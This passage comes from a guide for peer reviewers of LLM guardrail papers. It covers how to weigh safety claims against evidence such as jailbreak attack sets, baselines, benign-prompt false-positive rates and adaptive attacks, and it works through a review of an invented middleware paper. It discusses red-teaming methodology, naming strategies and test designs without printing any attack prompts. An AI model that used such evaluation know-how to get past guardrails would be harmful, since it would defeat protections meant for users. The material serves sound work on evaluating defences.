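*ADVERSA* (2026), which tests how guardrails hold up over several turns of conversation, offers less. It names the general strategies that worked but withholds the exact prompts, which researchers must request from the author. That is better than nothing, but access depends on one person continuing to respond.

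If even controlled access is too dangerous, authors can print a redacted example. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a model example that blanks out the pathogen and the method but keeps the structure of the question. They also give the approximate length of the deleted passages and rank the question's difficulty at the 54th percentile. Readers can judge what kind of test it was from this example, and an independent body that has seen the full set can vouch for the rest.

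Researchers with little compute can reasonably run a smaller test and make a smaller claim. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of Progent on a single graphics card. They dropped the travel tasks, which sent the model into very long loops, and reported doing so. They conclude that the result is "consistent with, but does not establish" the idea that fixed rules are harder to attack than detectors, which is about as much as the data can support.

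A small budget is a poor reason to leave out benign prompts or the run without the guardrail. Authors limited to 200 model calls would do better to run 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts, each with and without the guardrail, than to run 200 harmful prompts with the guardrail only.

Where fixed rules make a harmful action impossible, authors can give an argument instead of a detection rate, but the argument also needs evidence. Narisetty and colleagues borrow three conditions from a 1972 study of computer security: the check must run on every action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. Authors can address all three by publishing the rules and the code that applies them.

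They also have to state what the guarantee covers. Carlini and colleagues make this point about mathematical proofs for image classifiers, which generally show that no small change to a specific set of images can fool the classifier, but don't cover other images. Items 3, 5 and 10 still apply in full, because a rule can guarantee that no fraudulent payment goes through by blocking every payment. In the Progent test, the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended one.

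Some papers only explain how a system works and make no empirical claim. JMLR, a machine-learning journal, tells reviewers that such papers should clearly describe their contributions or the principles behind the system. Reviewers shouldn't reject these papers for lacking a detection rate.

Authors have to avoid unsupported empirical claims throughout the paper, including in the title. "We designed the middleware to block requests for dosing advice" describes an intention, but "the middleware blocks requests for dosing advice" is an empirical claim. ACL Rolling Review allows ambitious goals as motivation if the paper makes clear that it hasn't achieved them. A reviewer can search for "safe", "secure", "protects", "ensures" and "prevents", and ask the authors to support, reword or delete each claim that uses them.

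### The decision procedure

1. Write down the strongest claim in the paper. It is usually in the title, the abstract or the last paragraph. Write it as a buyer would understand it, since "robust" means more to a buyer than to most authors.
2. Find the evidence for that claim. Look for a number that measures the thing claimed, on the system described, at the threshold described. If the paper points to an appendix, look there before complaining.
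3. Decide what kind of gap remains.
4. Make the request that fits the gap.

The last two steps go together:

| Kind of gap | How to recognise it | What to ask for | If the authors don't supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing text | The authors could answer from their own records | A clarification | Assume the evidence doesn't exist, and ask for a narrower claim |
| Missing experiment | A further test that the authors could run would settle the matter | The experiment or a narrower claim, as the authors prefer | Reject |
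| Unsuitable design | More of the same test would leave the claim just as unsupported | A narrower claim, or a different kind of test | Reject |

In their audit, Evertz and colleagues kept the label "unclear from text" separate from their labels for actual flaws, and reviewers should do the same. If a paper doesn't state how the authors chose the threshold, a reviewer should say so rather than claim that they tuned it on the test set. The authors can quickly fix the omission, and the accusation may be wrong.

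Reviewers can tell a missing experiment from an unsuitable design by asking whether the same test with ten times as many prompts would support the claim. If a paper claims a false-positive rate below 1% after finding no false alarms among 50 benign prompts, finding none among 500 would be enough. If it claims that a guardrail withstands attackers based on a test with 100 old jailbreaks, testing 1,000 old jailbreaks wouldn't help.

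Under the *Acceptance Criteria* of TMLR, a machine-learning journal, authors can close a gap between claim and evidence by either adding evidence or making a smaller claim. The journal doesn't require a new benchmark record, and reviewers who aren't sure whether anyone would find a paper interesting should generally assume that someone would.

Rejection is for the cases that remain. The authors may refuse to narrow a claim that their evidence can't support. The results may contradict each other in a way that nobody can explain. Or the claim, once narrowed, may leave readers with nothing to learn, as when a guardrail adds nothing to a model that already refuses everything and the paper has no analysis of why. (With that analysis, it would be a perfectly good negative result.)

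### Modest claims and thin evidence

This procedure lets through papers with small tests, as long as they claim little. Some people will think that too lenient for safety research.

The argument for leniency is that a small true claim is still useful. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tests which defences cover which entries on a widely used list of ten LLM security risks. Most of its targets are not real applications but simple programs that echo the prompt. The paper also discloses that it omits an ablation that would have separated the effect of a real model's own training from that of the filters around it. According to the paper, its numbers should be read as "effective against the tested probes" and not as a guarantee about anything else. Someone deciding which defences to test properly could still use those numbers. Rejecting such papers would also favour large companies,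 which can afford large tests but often have products to sell.

The argument against this is that readers disregard the qualifications. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Few of them will read a limitations section. Jia and colleagues complain that OpenAI deployed Instruction Hierarchy, which did badly in their re-test, based on the kind of evaluation they criticise.

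That example is weaker than it looks because OpenAI's own researchers developed the method, so the company may have had other evidence and didn't need a reviewer's approval to deploy it. The original claims were also broad. The example shows the danger of making a broad claim on thin evidence, which a reviewer following the procedure above would catch.

Reviewers should treat imprecise evidence differently from incomplete evidence. A test with 50 prompts and a properly calculated confidence interval is imprecise, but readers can see that from the interval's width. A test without benign prompts or an undefended baseline is incomplete, and readers can't tell that from the reported number. Reviewers can therefore be lenient about sample size but strict about these comparisons, which take little extra work.

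The narrower claim also has to appear in the abstract, because buyers read that part. If the title promises protection for hospitals, mentioning on page nine that the test data were synthetic doesn't narrow the claim. A revision at least corrects the sentence buyers will quote, whereas after a rejection they can usually still find the preprint with its original wording.

### Habits that make reviews worse

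Reviewers who know how many things can go wrong in an evaluation tend to ask for checks on all of them. ACL Rolling Review warns that reviewers can always think of another experiment, and that a paper needs only enough evidence for its claims. Requests for anything further belong under suggestions. It likewise considers comparisons with closed commercial models reasonable only if they bear directly on the claim. A paper on a guardrail for Portuguese clinics needs results on Portuguese clinical questions, but not on a dozen English jailbreak sets.

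These habits are common enough that ACL Rolling Review now looks for them automatically. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a tool that has checked draft reviews since May 2026 for 10 of the 17 bad habits on the organisation's list, including demands for extra experiments and for closed models.

It is also a mistake to treat every successful attack as fatal to a paper's claim. If a paper claims that its guardrail cut attack success from 40% to 5%, a single successful attack is consistent with that claim. But one payment to an unlisted account refutes a claim that no attack can cause such a payment. The reviewer has to check the attack against the claim and its threat model before deciding what the attack proves.

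Some reviewers copy a paper's limitations section into their list of weaknesses. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to explain why a limitation invalidates the work before counting it as a reason to reject. Otherwise the authors who tested most thoroughly get the longest list of complaints, and others learn not to report limitations. Reviewers of a resubmission also shouldn't raise new objections to material from the first version, unless the revisions have produced contradictory or doubtful results.

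The number of checklist items a paper satisfies is a poor guide to how well it supports its safety claim. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy all of them and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. The ten items above have the same weakness. Eight of them are always required for a safety claim, including a test with the guardrail turned off. A paper that supplies only those eight supports its claim better than one that supplies nine but omits that test.

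Authors sometimes defend a missing false-positive rate by pointing to published papers that also lack one. Accepting that defense can be lazy reviewing. ACL Rolling Review lists reliance on a bad precedent among the common problems in papers, and reviewers are free to say that the earlier papers were wrong.

### A review of the invented paper

Suppose a reviewer receives the invented middleware paper with a few more details. Its results section gives all the counts, including the 84 harmful prompts that the bare model refused. The guardrail is a small classifier that the authors trained on public jailbreaks. The paper names the chat model but not its version. The authors identify refusals with a keyword search for phrases such as "I can't help". They conclude that the middleware "makes the assistant safe to deploy".

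| Item | What the paper reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and threat model | "Refuses 98% of harmful prompts"; "safe to deploy"; no attacker described | unsuitable design for the second claim |
| 2. Versions and configuration | Model named without a version; no threshold | missing text |
| 3. Baselines | Bare model refused 84 of 100; no cheap substitute | missing experiment |
| 4. Error rates | Guardrail blocked 60 of 100 harmful and 0 of 50 benign prompts | missing text (how the authors chose the threshold) |
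| 5. Benign prompts | 50 prompts of unstated origin, run only with the middleware | missing text and missing experiment |
| 6. Attack set | 100 prompts from one public set; overlap with training data not stated | missing text |
| 7. Adaptive attack | None | none, if the authors narrow the claim |
| 8. Labels and judge | Keyword search, not checked by hand | missing experiment |
| 9. Ablation | One guardrail, with no other part credited | none |
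| 10. Numbers and costs | Counts, but no intervals or delay | missing text for the intervals, missing experiment for the delay |

TMLR asks reviewers to summarise the contribution and then answer yes or no, with an explanation, on whether the evidence supports the claims. In that form, the review might read:

> The paper puts a classifier in front of a chat model and tests the system on 100 harmful and 50 benign prompts. Its most useful result is that refusals of harmful prompts rise from 84 with the bare model to 98 with the middleware, and including the bare model is a strength of the paper. The evidence does not support the claims as written. The abstract credits the middleware with all 98 refusals, the test covers one public set instead of harmful prompts in general, and the conclusion that the assistant is "safe to deploy" goes far beyond any test in the paper. The rise itself is convincing,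 because an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.13% or less however the two sets of refusals overlap. The following changes could alter this recommendation. Please (1) state the chat model's version, the guardrail's threshold and how you chose it, and add 95% intervals and the delay on benign prompts; (2) check the guardrail's training data for copies or near copies of the 100 harmful prompts and, if you find any, report the results without them; (3) run the same prompts with a short safety instruction in place of the middleware; (4) test at least 300 ordinary requests and, separately, some harmless requests that look suspicious, with and without the middleware, because your clean result on 50 benign prompts is compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 6%; (5) read the 140 replies that the model itself wrote to harmful prompts, and report how often the keyword search was wrong; and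 (6) delete "safe to deploy". The narrower claim suggested below doesn't require an adaptive attack. A second chat model and a second set of harmful prompts would make the result more useful, but these are only suggestions.

The reviewer also offers a replacement for the sentence in the abstract, using only data that the paper already has:

> On 100 harmful prompts from one public set, adding the middleware raised the number refused from 84 to 98, and the guardrail blocked none of 50 benign prompts. We did not test attacks designed to get past it.

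TMLR editors can accept a paper, accept it with minor revision, or reject it. If the authors changed nothing, rejection would be right. But the problem is the claim, which they can fix by following the review, so the paper should be accepted with minor revision.

A plausible reply comes back three weeks later. The authors supply the version, the intervals and the delay, and explain that they fixed the threshold on other data. They read the 140 replies and find no errors in the counts. They add two sets of harmless prompts and the safety instruction:

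| Refused by | Bare model | Short safety instruction | Middleware and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, out of 100 | 84 | 91 | 98 |
| Ordinary requests, out of 500 | 4 | 21 | 9 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests, out of 100 | 9 | 26 | 20 |

They also report that 12 of the harmful prompts closely resemble items in the guardrail's training data. Without those 12, the system refused 86 of the remaining 88 prompts and the bare model refused 73. They delete the phrase "safe to deploy" and decline to run an adaptive attack because they don't have time.

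The reviewer now answers yes to the question about evidence and recommends accepting the paper with minor revision. The improvement survives the removal of the near copies. The middleware has a price, since it more than doubles refusals of ordinary requests, to 1.8% (95% interval 0.8% to 3.4%), but the instruction costs users more. The authors still shouldn't write that the middleware stops more harmful prompts than the instruction does, because the lead is only seven prompts and they haven't reported the instruction's result without the 12 near copies. The last request is to put the cleaner figures in the abstract:

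> On 88 harmful prompts from one public set, adding the middleware raised refusals from 73 to 86. It also raised refusals of ordinary requests from 4 to 9 out of 500. We did not test attacks designed to get past it.

If the authors had supplied all the same data but insisted on "safe to deploy", the recommendation would have stayed at reject.
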